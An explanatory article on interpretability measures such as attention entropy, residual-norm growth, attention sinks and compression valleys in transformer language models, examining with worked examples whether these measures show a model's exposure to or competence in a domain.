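# Attention entropy and residual-norm growth as signs of how a language model handles a kind of input

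## The measurements and what they are taken to show

A language model converts a text into long lists of numbers before it predicts the next word, and anyone with a copy of the model can record them. Researchers use some of these numbers to judge how well a model handles a *domain*, which is a kind of input such as English news, Python code or chemical notation. *Attention entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. *Last-token attention* measures where the final input token's attention goes. The *residual norm* is the length of the vector that the model keeps for each token. This length tends to grow from layer to layer. Researchers usually take focused attention and long vectors in the late layers as signs that the model handles the domain well.

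These measurements are attractive because they need only one pass of the text through the model and no answer key. They could be evidence of exposure, familiarity or competence. *Exposure* is how much text of a given kind, or which exact text, the training data contained. *Familiarity* is a difference inside the model between inputs that were common in training and inputs that were not. *Competence* is measured success on a task. A model trained on a lot of chemical notation may still count atoms badly, so a measurement that correlates with exposure may not correlate with competence. Most of the studies date from 2025 and 2026, and most report correlations in small models with public weights.

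### How a transformer processes a text

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens* (words, parts of words or single characters), and the model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. In a mid-sized model that vector holds a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens there as a series of additions. Each token has a running vector, its *residual stream*. An attention block computes something from this vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds the result. A feed-forward block then computes something from the one vector alone, and adds again. If x is the vector that enters a layer, then

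x′ = x + Attention(x and the earlier tokens' vectors)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. No block overwrites the vector.

The attention block consists of several *heads* that work side by side. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every visible position j (the token itself and those before it) a key vector kⱼ. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score sᵢⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into *attention weights*:

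aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If four visible tokens have scores of 2.83, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 17, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 20, so the weights are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Four equal scores would give weights of 0.25 each. Each token also has a value vector, which the head multiplies by the token's weight before adding up the products. Ferrando and colleagues point out that weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A heavily weighted token can therefore contribute very little. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5.

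Before each block does its work, a modern transformer rescales the vector that goes in. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β, coordinate by coordinate:

LayerNorm(z) = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

Many recent models, Llama 2 among them, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

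RMSNorm(z) = γ · z / √(mean of the squared coordinates)

This changes only the copy that enters the block; the residual stream keeps its length. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an *unembedding* matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Attention entropy and its variants

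Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of one token's attention weights in one head:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Four attention weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.386 nats, the logarithm of 4. Weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.588 nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it can be read as an effective number of tokens, which is 4 for the even weights and about 1.8 for the uneven ones.

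Attention entropy depends on how many tokens a head can see as well as on how selective it is. A head that weights eight visible tokens equally has an entropy of 2.079 nats, compared with 1.386 for four, though it is no less selective. The maximum is log n for n visible tokens, so it varies between domains that need different numbers of tokens. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) reports a median of 28 tokens per molecule in canonical SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a short line of characters, and 101 in SELFIES, a later and longer notation. The maximum entropies for those two lengths are 3.33 and 4.62 nats, regardless of how the model processes the chemistry.

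*Normalised attention entropy* divides H by log n, so that it lies between 0 and 1. At the first token log n is zero and the ratio is undefined, so researchers either leave that position out or set it to 0. Dividing by log n gives every length the same maximum, but a head's normalised entropy can still change with length. For example, a head that always spreads its weight evenly over four tokens has a raw entropy of 1.386 at every length, but its normalised entropy falls from 1 with 4 visible tokens to 0.5 with 16 and 0.25 with 256. Which of the two measures is fairer therefore depends on what the head does.

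*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines two more variants. Top-k entropy keeps the k largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1 and takes their entropy, which excludes the long tail of tiny weights. Fixed-position entropy does this with the weights on the first 256 visible positions. Its maximum stops rising once a text is longer than 256 tokens, but it ignores all later positions, including the immediate neighbours of a token far into the text. Other papers report concentration rather than spread. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for telling whether a text was in a model's training data, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution. When the uniform distribution covers exactly the n visible tokens, this equals log n − H, which carries the same information as H but rises as attention becomes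 more concentrated. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) uses the square root of the sum of squared weights. The values for the two small examples are as follows.

| Measure | Four weights of 0.25 | 0.85 and three of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy (nats) | 1.386 | 0.588 |
| Normalised attention entropy | 1 | 0.424 |
| Top-2 entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.215 |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 0 | 0.799 |
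| Root of summed squares | 0.5 | 0.854 |

None of these measures depends on which token gets the weight. A head can have the same entropy whether it puts 0.85 of its weight on the decisive word of a question or on a comma. Many heads also put weight on the first token whatever it is (an *attention sink*), and they can have low entropy for that reason alone. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) therefore describes each head by several numbers, including the weight on the current token, the weight on the first token and the normalised entropy.

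### What averaging discards

A model with 36 layers of 32 heads produces 1,152 entropies for every token, but a paper usually reports one number or one curve, which depends on the order of averaging. Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in one layer and then take the entropy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, take the normalised entropy of each head and then average. If one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B, each has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is also 0. Averaging the weights first gives each token a weight of 0.5, and the entropy is 0.693. Because entropy is concave, averaging the weights first never gives a lower value, and the gap between the two results measures how much the heads' attention differs. A high value from Li and colleagues' method may mean that each head spreads its attention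 widely, or that the heads focus sharply on different tokens.

Averaging attention entropy over tokens mixes positions with different maximums, because earlier tokens have fewer tokens to attend to. Under uniform attention, the eighth token of a text has an entropy of 2.079, but the mean over all eight tokens is 1.326. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) avoids this by dividing each position's entropy by that position's maximum before averaging, and by skipping the first position. The mean still doesn't show whether one unusual word or the whole text changed it.

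Averaging over layers can cancel out real changes. *From Syntax to Semantics* (2026) follows a model learning to translate SMILES strings, during the part of training when it comes to handle chirality, the left- or right-handedness of a molecule. Attention entropy fell in the encoder's intermediate layers, while attention to the characters marking handedness rose in deeper ones. A single figure for the whole network would have mixed the change in how widely attention was spread with the change in where it was directed.

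### Last-token attention

The prediction of the next token comes from the final token's vector, which is why many studies record only the weights of that position. Chen and colleagues give the further reason that the final token gathers information from the whole preceding context. Last-token attention can mean the full set of these weights, or the share that falls on a named span S of the input:

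share(S) = Σ over j in S of aₙⱼ

where n is the final position. Raja and colleagues use the share that falls on the tokens of a molecule, in layers 17 to 24 of a model with 36 layers.

A long span receives more total attention than a short one even when every token receives equal weight. In a 100-token prompt, uniform attention gives 0.25 to a molecule of 25 tokens and 0.8 to one of 80. Dividing each share by the span's fraction of the prompt gives 1 in both cases. This corrects for length but not for position, which matters because many heads attend more to nearby tokens. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) addresses position by comparing the attention at positions where the next token is a chemical term with the attention at the nearest position in the same answer where it is not. The paper calls the resulting differences "descriptive" and does not claim that the attention contributes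 causally to the prediction.

Last-token attention also cannot show information that reaches the final token indirectly. In an early layer, information may pass from a molecule's tokens to the full stop after them, and in a later layer from the full stop to the final token. The molecule's recorded share of attention is then small, although the prediction depends on the molecule.

### Residual norm

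The residual norm is the Euclidean length of a token's residual-stream vector at a given layer:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … )

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction but have norms of 5 and 10. RMSNorm divides the first by 3.54 and the second by 7.07, so both become (0.85, 1.13), before a learned scale that is the same for both. LayerNorm also gives both the same output. The next block therefore receives identical input from either vector. Most models normalise once more before the unembedding, so a longer final vector does not by itself make a prediction more confident.

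The length of a token's residual vector affects how much later updates can turn it. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of norm 5 turns it by about 11 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of norm 10 by less than 6. A token whose norm is already large is therefore harder for the remaining layers to redirect. The large norm might reflect a settled interpretation, or only an accumulation that nothing has corrected.

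*Norm growth* is the increase from one layer to the next. When a layer adds an update u, the new length follows from

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 x·u

Growth in the residual norm depends on both the size of the update and how closely its direction matches that of the existing vector. Adding (3, 4) to (3, 4) doubles the norm from 5 to 10. Adding (−4, 3), which has the same length, gives (−1, 7), with a norm of about 7.07. A growth curve cannot show how much of the change came from size and how much from direction.

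Studies also average norms. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, averages the norm at each layer over the tokens of a question's subject, then over all questions in a category, and reports the ratio between categories. A ratio is suitable because norms at different depths and in different models have no common scale. The choice of tokens can determine the result, because the first token sometimes has a few coordinates far larger than all others (*massive activations*), and its norm then dominates the mean.

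### Other entropies

Some papers report both attention entropy and *output entropy*, which is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Output entropy is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. Either entropy can be low while the other is high. A step in a calculation can focus attention on two earlier numbers and still leave the model unsure of the result, while a predictable word can draw on a whole paragraph. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between the two entropies over 97,995 generated tokens, so each accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in the other. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the first fifth of generated answers with the last fifth. Attention entropy rose in every model, while output entropy rose in some and fell in others, in one case from 0.528 to 0.002. Part of the rise in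 attention entropy could again be due to length, since later tokens have more text to attend to.

*Matrix entropy* is the entropy of the singular values of a matrix formed by stacking the vectors of all tokens, after those values are scaled to sum to 1. The singular values measure the amount of variation along the matrix's main directions. The exponential of matrix entropy is the effective rank. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie along one line, so their matrix entropy is 0 and their effective rank is 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a matrix entropy of 0.693 and an effective rank of 2. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) computes effective rank alongside attention entropy for a family of Polish language models. It also computes an entropy over the neuron activations in a single vector, which it calls "spectral entropy". Because these entropies use different distributions,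 the claim that "entropy is lower for familiar inputs" is ambiguous unless it names the distribution.

### From exposure to competence

The usual inference from these measurements to a verdict on a domain has four links:

1. Exposure makes an input familiar to the model.
2. Familiarity produces focused attention and large norms in the late layers.
3. Focused attention and large norms mean good representations, that is, vectors that encode what a task needs.
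4. Good representations mean competence.

Researchers use attention entropy and residual-norm growth to infer both a model's past exposure to a kind of text and its competence with it. The inference about exposure depends as much on how often unfamiliar text produces the same sign as on how often familiar text does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 percent of familiar texts and 40 percent of unfamiliar texts produce focused attention. If half of all texts are familiar, a text that produces focused attention has only a two-thirds probability of being familiar.

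Zaree and colleagues write that phrases that were frequent in training "may induce sharper and more consistent attention weights", and they explicitly reason backward from this, treating attention as "a measurable signal of model familiarity". Supporting the step from exposure to familiarity requires a model whose training data are known, and seen and unseen texts that match in length, date and style. Two models trained alike except for the texts in question would be better still. Without such a match, a difference in the model's internal measurements between old and recent news could come from the topics.

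To link familiarity to attention and norms, a comparison has to hold the number of tokens and the wording of the prompt fixed, and include strange inputs. *How Perturbations Propagate* routinely tests heads on one such input, a random token sequence given twice. The test measures how strongly each token in the repeat attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head with a high score focuses its attention sharply on a sequence that nobody ever wrote, because the sequence repeats within the prompt.

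The case for norms is more indirect. Ferrando and colleagues describe a feed-forward block as a memory in which each neuron detects a pattern and, when it fires, adds a stored vector to the residual stream. A familiar input might activate more neurons, or activate them more strongly, and so receive larger updates. This is plausible, but the stored vectors can also cancel one another, in which case more firing would add little to the norm.

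*MolLingo* (2026) takes focused attention to mean a good representation. It compares two ways of presenting a molecule to a model with 7 billion parameters. With raw SMILES, the attention was spread evenly, which the paper takes to reflect "the inability of the LLM" to connect the characters with chemically meaningful parts. When the molecule was instead divided into blocks and given with their common names, the attention settled on the relevant block. But these names are ordinary chemical vocabulary, so the contrast may come more from the words than from any difference in how well the model understood the structure. A proper test would train a *probe*, a simple model that reads a property from the internal vectors, on both inputs, then artificially sharpen or flatten the attention and check whether the probe's accuracy rises and falls with it. *From Syntax to Semantics* reports that entropy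 falls just as its model's skill jumps, but says that such interventions would be needed to establish the role of individual heads.

However, in one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, broad attention contributed more to performance than narrow attention. Chen and colleagues sorted the model's heads by their entropy on 11 tasks. The low-entropy heads mostly showed sink behaviour. The high-entropy heads spread their attention selectively over tokens far apart in the text, and switching them off damaged performance most.

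The last step, from representation to competence, requires task scores on the same inputs. Preferably, it also compares right and wrong answers within one domain, to rule out the domain's general difficulty as the cause of the result. A probe may find a property that the model never uses in its answer. Someone who only wants to predict performance can skip the question of representation and test whether entropy or norm predicts correct answers on new items better than text length or the model's own output probabilities do. Success would justify using the measure for prediction but would not explain why it works. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does not claim even this predictive link, and states that lower entropies "do not identify the attended content or imply better task performance".

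Earlier work showed both the appeal and the weakness of this inference. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older transformer in which tokens attend in both directions, on nested list operations such as "take the maximum". On a simplified version of the task, where the model reached 95.1 percent accuracy, the most attended token in the later layers was often the correct answer, and one could guess the output from a picture of the attention weights. They also trained BERT to name the winner of a game of noughts and crosses. It got every case right, but its attention maps did not show the two-dimensional patterns on which the answer depends.

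## Norm growth and first-token attention on ordinary text

On almost any text, and to a large extent on nonsense, residual norms grow from layer to layer and many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token. Long vectors in late layers and focused attention are also the supposed signs that a model handles a domain well, so only a departure from the usual pattern can be evidence about a domain.

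### Growth from layer to layer

The best-documented case is GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. On several dozen short texts, most of which GPT-4 had written to resemble GPT-2's training data, the norm grew exponentially, by about 4.5 percent per layer, between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, it doubles roughly every 16 layers and becomes almost five times as large over those 36 layers. The same rate over all 48 layers would make it about eight times as large.

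These figures exclude position 0, where the software inserts an end-of-text marker before every prompt. The norm there rises sharply in the first layers and then follows a different curve from the norm at other positions. Other models of the period fit the pattern less closely. The norm grows faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small, grows exponentially over long stretches of layers in most of the larger models, and falls at certain layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

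To increase the norm by 4.5 percent, an update must be 4.5 percent as long as the existing vector if the two point the same way, and about 30 percent as long if they are at right angles, because √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30. In GPT-2 XL the updates are far too short to produce this growth at right angles, so part of each update must reinforce directions already in the stream. That reinforcement could come from successive layers strengthening the same interpretation of the text, or from a fixed direction that they add to every text.

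### Where the growth comes from

Each block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, so growth in the stream's norm does not by itself make the updates larger. In GPT-2 XL, however, the updates grow at about the same rate as the stream, except that those from the attention blocks grow more slowly after about layer 30. The weights of later layers may produce larger outputs, or some property of the input that remains after normalisation may increase the outputs of later blocks. For example, if two vectors have equal length but one contains more of the patterns that a feed-forward block detects, that one would receive the larger update.

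Most of the evidence suggests that the growth comes from the weights. In each attention head, one matrix product determines what the head adds to the residual stream for each token it attends to. The size of these products grows with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the feed-forward block in every layer was given random vectors of the same norm, the outputs still grew exponentially between layers 30 and 43, at the rate seen on real text. Random vectors don't come from any kind of text, so at least this part of the growth does not depend on what the model reads.

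But the mechanism is only partly clear. Random vectors activate about four times as many feed-forward neurons as vectors from real text and produce outputs with much larger norms. None of the feed-forward weight matrices grows at the expected rate when measured alone. Instead, the share of active neurons rises between layer 5 and about layer 20 for both random vectors and text.

The favoured explanation for why training produces such weights is that normalisation makes it easier to dilute old information with larger additions than to cancel it. Suppose that a feature accounts for a fifth of a token's vector and a later block should remove it. If the vector's norm is 10, the block has to subtract a vector of length 2, and if the norm is 20, a vector of length 4. The block's normalised input is the same in both cases, so it doesn't indicate which length is right. Writing new information at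 a larger size avoids this problem. If GPT-2 XL writes a feature at layer 5 and never changes it, the feature's share of the vector falls to about a fifth of its original value by layer 41.

The falling norms in some EleutherAI models are evidence against this explanation, since they suggest that blocks can cancel earlier content. This might be possible where the norm is predictable enough for the learned weights to match it. Training also often includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which should discourage this kind of growth. But many training programs exempt the learned scales in LayerNorm, so these scales can grow and produce larger outputs without being penalized.

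### How much norms differ within a layer

If norm growth is mostly built into the weights, a domain can affect the norm only through differences between inputs at the same layer, and these may be small. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports that in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, residual vectors form a "thin shell", meaning their lengths are nearly equal.

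Random vectors in high-dimensional space tend to have similar norms. A vector with d independent, normally distributed coordinates of variance 1 has a norm close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. With 4,096 coordinates, the norm is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 1 percent. Coordinates in a real model are correlated, which increases this percentage. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 directions, it would be about 7 percent.

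Guda also argues that normalisation at every layer should keep the norm in a narrow range. This is less convincing for models that normalise only the copy entering each block, because nothing then limits the norm of the stream itself. The measurement is better evidence for a narrow range, and it implies that a 5 percent difference in norm between two domains could be large relative to the normal spread. The difference might still matter little for the output, since Guda's interventions indicate that behaviour depends much more on the direction of the vectors than on their length.

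### Massive activations and attention sinks

Tokens have nearly equal norms, with the first token as the main exception. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the first token's norm in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The norm typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. This growth comes from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates.

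The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its vector. When the tokenizer puts the same start marker before every text, that vector is identical for a poem and a computer program. Its norm therefore carries no information about the domain, but it can distort the mean norm of a text. If the first token has a norm of 1,000 and every other token a norm of 10, the mean is 59.5 for a text of 20 tokens and 19.9 for one of 100. The shorter text's mean is about three times as large, even though all tokens after the first have the same norm in both texts.

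Gemma 7B, one of the six models, develops the imbalance differently. All its norms start high, but those of the ordinary tokens fall and rise again only in the late layers. If norm growth were a sign of familiarity, this fall would imply that every text becomes less familiar to the model towards the middle layers.

Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examines how a sink works in Meta's Llama 3 8B. An attention score depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors and on the angle between them. The first token's key is unusually short, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which is enough for a high score. Its value vector is also very short, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

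Softmax can explain this pattern. It makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models with an extra artificial key in every head, with its value vector fixed at zero. About 73 percent of the heads then used the artificial key as their sink, and none used the first token. The models predicted text as well as before. At 1 billion parameters, they also tried replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1. The share of sink heads fell from 45 percent to 2.5 percent, while the loss on new text rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Sinks seem to be a by-product of softmax that models largely don't need.

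### Compression valleys

Massive activations also affect the matrix entropy of a text's token vectors. In many decoder-only models, this entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the last layers, a pattern known as a *compression valley*. The drop looks as if the model were condensing the text into a few essential directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the valley in matrix entropy begins where the first token's norm jumps. Across the layers of the six models they studied, changes in the norm correlated with changes in matrix entropy at −0.9, and more weakly, at 0.58, with the share of sink heads one layer later. In each model, the jump occurs at the same layer whatever the input. In Pythia 410M, a research model from EleutherAI, it occurs at layer 5.

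They also proved that a massive activation must lower the matrix entropy. Let M be the squared norm of the first token and R the sum of the squared norms of all other tokens. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of token vectors, then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the other vectors lie along the line of the first. The proof takes one step. σ₁² is the largest total that anyone can obtain by projecting all the vectors onto a single direction and adding up the squared lengths. Projecting them onto the first token's own direction gives M + αR, so the maximum is at least that large.

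The squared singular values sum to M + R. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculate matrix entropy from these squares, so one direction accounts for at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total. In a text of 100 tokens where the first has a norm of 1,000 and the other 99 have norms of 10, M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900. Even if α is zero, one direction accounts for at least 99 percent of the total, and the entropy can be at most 0.10 nats, compared with a maximum of 4.61 for any text of 100 tokens.

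This bound holds even if the other 99 vectors are all at right angles to one another, which is as varied as they can be. Without the first token, their matrix entropy would be 4.60 nats. A compression valley can therefore appear even when the model has condensed nothing in the text. To find out whether the words' vectors have become more alike, researchers need to calculate the entropy without the first token.

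Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the link between massive activations and compression by deleting what the first feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens instead of exceeding it a hundredfold. The entropy measure stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M, deleting the corresponding updates in layers 5 to 7 also removed the compression, but the sinks remained. The theorem covers only compression, and the Pythia result shows that sinks can have other causes.

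### Which layers hold the most useful vectors

One way to test whether large norms mark good representations is to check whether the layers with the largest norms hold the most useful vectors. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) provides the data on usefulness. It tested vectors from each layer of several models as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into categories and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

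Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the average norm of all tokens except the first keeps growing with depth. Both groups studied Pythia and Llama 3 models. In these models, the norms of ordinary tokens peak well after the layers that give the best summaries. The first token's norm, by contrast, is already enormous in the middle layers. Whether large norms accompany useful vectors therefore depends on which tokens are averaged.

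Compression does not explain the advantage of the middle layers either, at least not in general. Skean and colleagues found the same advantage in BERT, where matrix entropy stays high throughout, and in Mamba, which does not use attention and where matrix entropy changes little with depth. They did find strong associations between several measures of the vectors and task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M. But one model has only a couple of dozen layers, and almost any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will be associated.

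The late layers are best at predicting the next token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the unembedding to every layer's vectors and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed flat until about halfway through the network and then rose steeply. But probes trained on each layer for the same questions did best between a quarter and three quarters of the way through.

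Comparing layers with the unembedding favors the last layer, because training fits the unembedding to that layer, whereas each probe is fitted to its own. Even so, the results show that how good a representation is depends on its use. Late-layer vectors with large norms are ready for predicting the next token, but shorter vectors from earlier layers are often better for classifying a text.

### Sinks in different domains and on nonsense

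Gu and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on the domain. They ran GPT-2 XL, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 100 texts from each of the 17 available parts of the Pile, a public training collection. These parts include court opinions, program code, medical papers, mathematics exercises and company emails. They counted a head as a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. The share of such heads was similar in all 17 domains at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, and fluctuated slightly at 0.4.

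This is good evidence that sinks occur in every domain, but the measure is coarse. A head whose weight on the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.5 still counts as a sink. If one head stops being a sink on program code and another becomes one, the share stays the same. In models where more than 90 percent of heads are sinks on ordinary text, the share also has little room to increase. The test therefore does not rule out differences in individual heads or in how the heads distribute their remaining weight.

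Two artificial inputs show more clearly what sinks depend on: a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a single random token repeated many times. The table gives the percentage of heads that are sinks.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
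| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Random tokens are about as unfamiliar as an input can be, yet at least 70 percent of heads in every model remain sinks. Much of the low attention entropy on ordinary text would therefore also appear on unseen, unpredictable text. The share of heads that are sinks does fall on random tokens, most of all in Mistral 7B, so attention entropy may rise because fewer heads are idle rather than because active heads lose focus.

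Repetition removes the sinks in three of the models because it makes all positions identical. These models do not add position information to the token vectors, so every copy of the token starts with the same vector. Each head then averages identical value vectors, which gives the same result whatever the attention weights are, so every position receives the same update at each layer. All the copies develop the massive activation that normally appears at the first token, and attention spreads over them. GPT-2 XL does add a learned position vector to each token, which keeps the first position distinct. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens, the sink moved to the fifth.

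A sequence of identical tokens is very easy to continue, but attention to it is broad. Its average residual norm is also very large in the three models, even excluding the first position. Repetition can therefore reverse the usual attention signal and exaggerate the norm signal without any change in how well the model knows a domain.

### Sinks as a product of training

Sinks depend on the total amount of text a model is trained on. Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters on different amounts of text for the same number of steps. With 5 billion tokens, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 steps and kept increasing. With 50 or 100 million tokens, fewer than 1 percent of heads became sinks. But this result does not show that a model has more sinks on domains it has seen more often.

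The share of sink heads is not a reliable measure of competence either. Within a family of models, larger versions tend to have both more sinks and better scores, but this pattern doesn't hold across families. Meta's OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size but perform about equally well. Gu and colleagues also found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18 to 41 percent, while the loss on new text got slightly worse, from 3.73 to 3.80.

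### Active and dormant heads

Individual heads can respond strongly to the domain even if the overall share of sinks does not. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, identified a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on program code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. A head is *dormant* when it puts most of its weight on the first token and adds very little to the residual stream, and *active* when it attends to relevant tokens and changes the prediction.

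This head's dormancy on Wikipedia suggests that it does a job that matters for code and seldom arises in encyclopedia articles. The dormancy doesn't show whether the model handles those articles well or badly. Any difference in the head's entropy between the two domains would reflect this specialization.

Guo and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in a one-layer, one-head model, which was small enough to analyse completely. They generated sequences in which each character usually depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the sequence instead repeated the character just before the trigger. The trained head attended to that preceding character at triggers and to the start marker otherwise. When they switched the head off, the model could no longer copy after triggers, but its other predictions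 were as good as before.

This head focuses its attention sharply on the character to be copied when it is active and on the start marker when it is dormant. Low entropy therefore cannot distinguish a head that determines the next character from one that has no effect on it.

The toy model also suggests how sinks develop. If the head has nothing to add at most positions, attention to ordinary tokens makes predictions worse, while attention to a token with a small value vector does little harm. Training therefore raises the attention score for that token. As the token receives more attention, whatever remains in its value vector disturbs the output more, so training shrinks the vector further. In a simplified mathematical version of the model, the score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

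Massive activations appeared only in toy models with three or more layers trained with Adam, the usual training algorithm. With plain gradient descent, the first token's norm did not become unusually large. The training algorithm can therefore affect how large norms become, even when the training text is the same.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sink strength also varies between texts of the same kind. They ran 20,000 educational web texts through Pythia 410M and compared the prompts with the strongest and weakest sinks. The differences were concentrated in the middle and last layers, while attention entropy in the early layers hardly changed. They describe this as an adaptation to prompt complexity, but because they selected the prompts by sink strength, the comparison does not show that complexity was the cause. The variation also means that a handful of texts is too small a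 sample for comparing domains.

### Entropy by depth

Attention entropy also follows a typical pattern across layers. In most of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined, their entropy score fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers and stayed low. Heads in the early layers mostly gather information from the whole text, many in the middle layers are sinks, and many in the late layers attend to the current or preceding token. In Bloom 1.7B, the only one of these models without rotary position encoding, entropy rose again near the end. Rotary encoding represents position by rotating queries and keys, which makes it easy for a head to single out a token at a fixed distance.

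Chen and colleagues report a three-phase profile that recurs in several families of open models. They also report similar patterns among individual heads in models with the same arrangement of layers and heads. Some of the heads they sorted in Qwen3-0.6B had consistently high or consistently low entropy on all 11 tasks. They conclude that attention entropy is largely a stable property of the architecture. A comparison of two domains should therefore use the same heads at the same depth of the same model. The 11 tasks are a modest sample, though, and the entropy of a consistently low-entropy head can still vary within its low range.

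Chen and colleagues tracked attention entropy in a 573-million-parameter model during training and saw a general decline. Heads in the deep layers became different from one another earlier than those in the shallow layers. As with sinks, this links lower entropy to more training overall. It doesn't show whether entropy fell further on the kinds of text that were common in the training data.

Low-entropy heads are not always idle. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained versions of this model that ran two heads of one layer a second time. In layer 16, repeating the two heads with the highest entropy lowered perplexity by 0.47, compared with 0.18 for the two with the lowest. In layer 2, the improvements were almost equal, at 0.52 for the highest-entropy pair and 0.47 for the lowest. If the low-entropy heads in layer 2 had been doing nothing, running them again should not have helped.

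### Attention entropy without the first token

A sink can greatly distort attention entropy. Suppose a head sees eleven tokens and puts 0.94 of its weight on the first and 0.006 on each of the other ten. Its normalised entropy is 0.15, which looks like sharp focus. Without the first token, the ten weights are equal, so the normalised entropy is 1.0, the maximum. The table compares this head with two others that also see eleven tokens.

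| Attention weights | Normalised entropy | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 on the first token, 0.006 on each of the others | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.94 on one later word, 0.006 on each of the others | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 on the first token, 0.02 on each of the others | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The first two heads differ in entropy only when the first token is left out. The third head differs from the first only in the size of its sink, and both attend equally to all ten words of the text. If the first and third were the same head in two domains, its entropy would rise from 0.15 to 0.40 with no change in how it divided attention among the words. A researcher might take that rise as a sign that the second domain was less familiar.

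An exact formula separates the two influences. If s is the weight on the first token and H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1, then

H = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) + (1 − s) · H_rest

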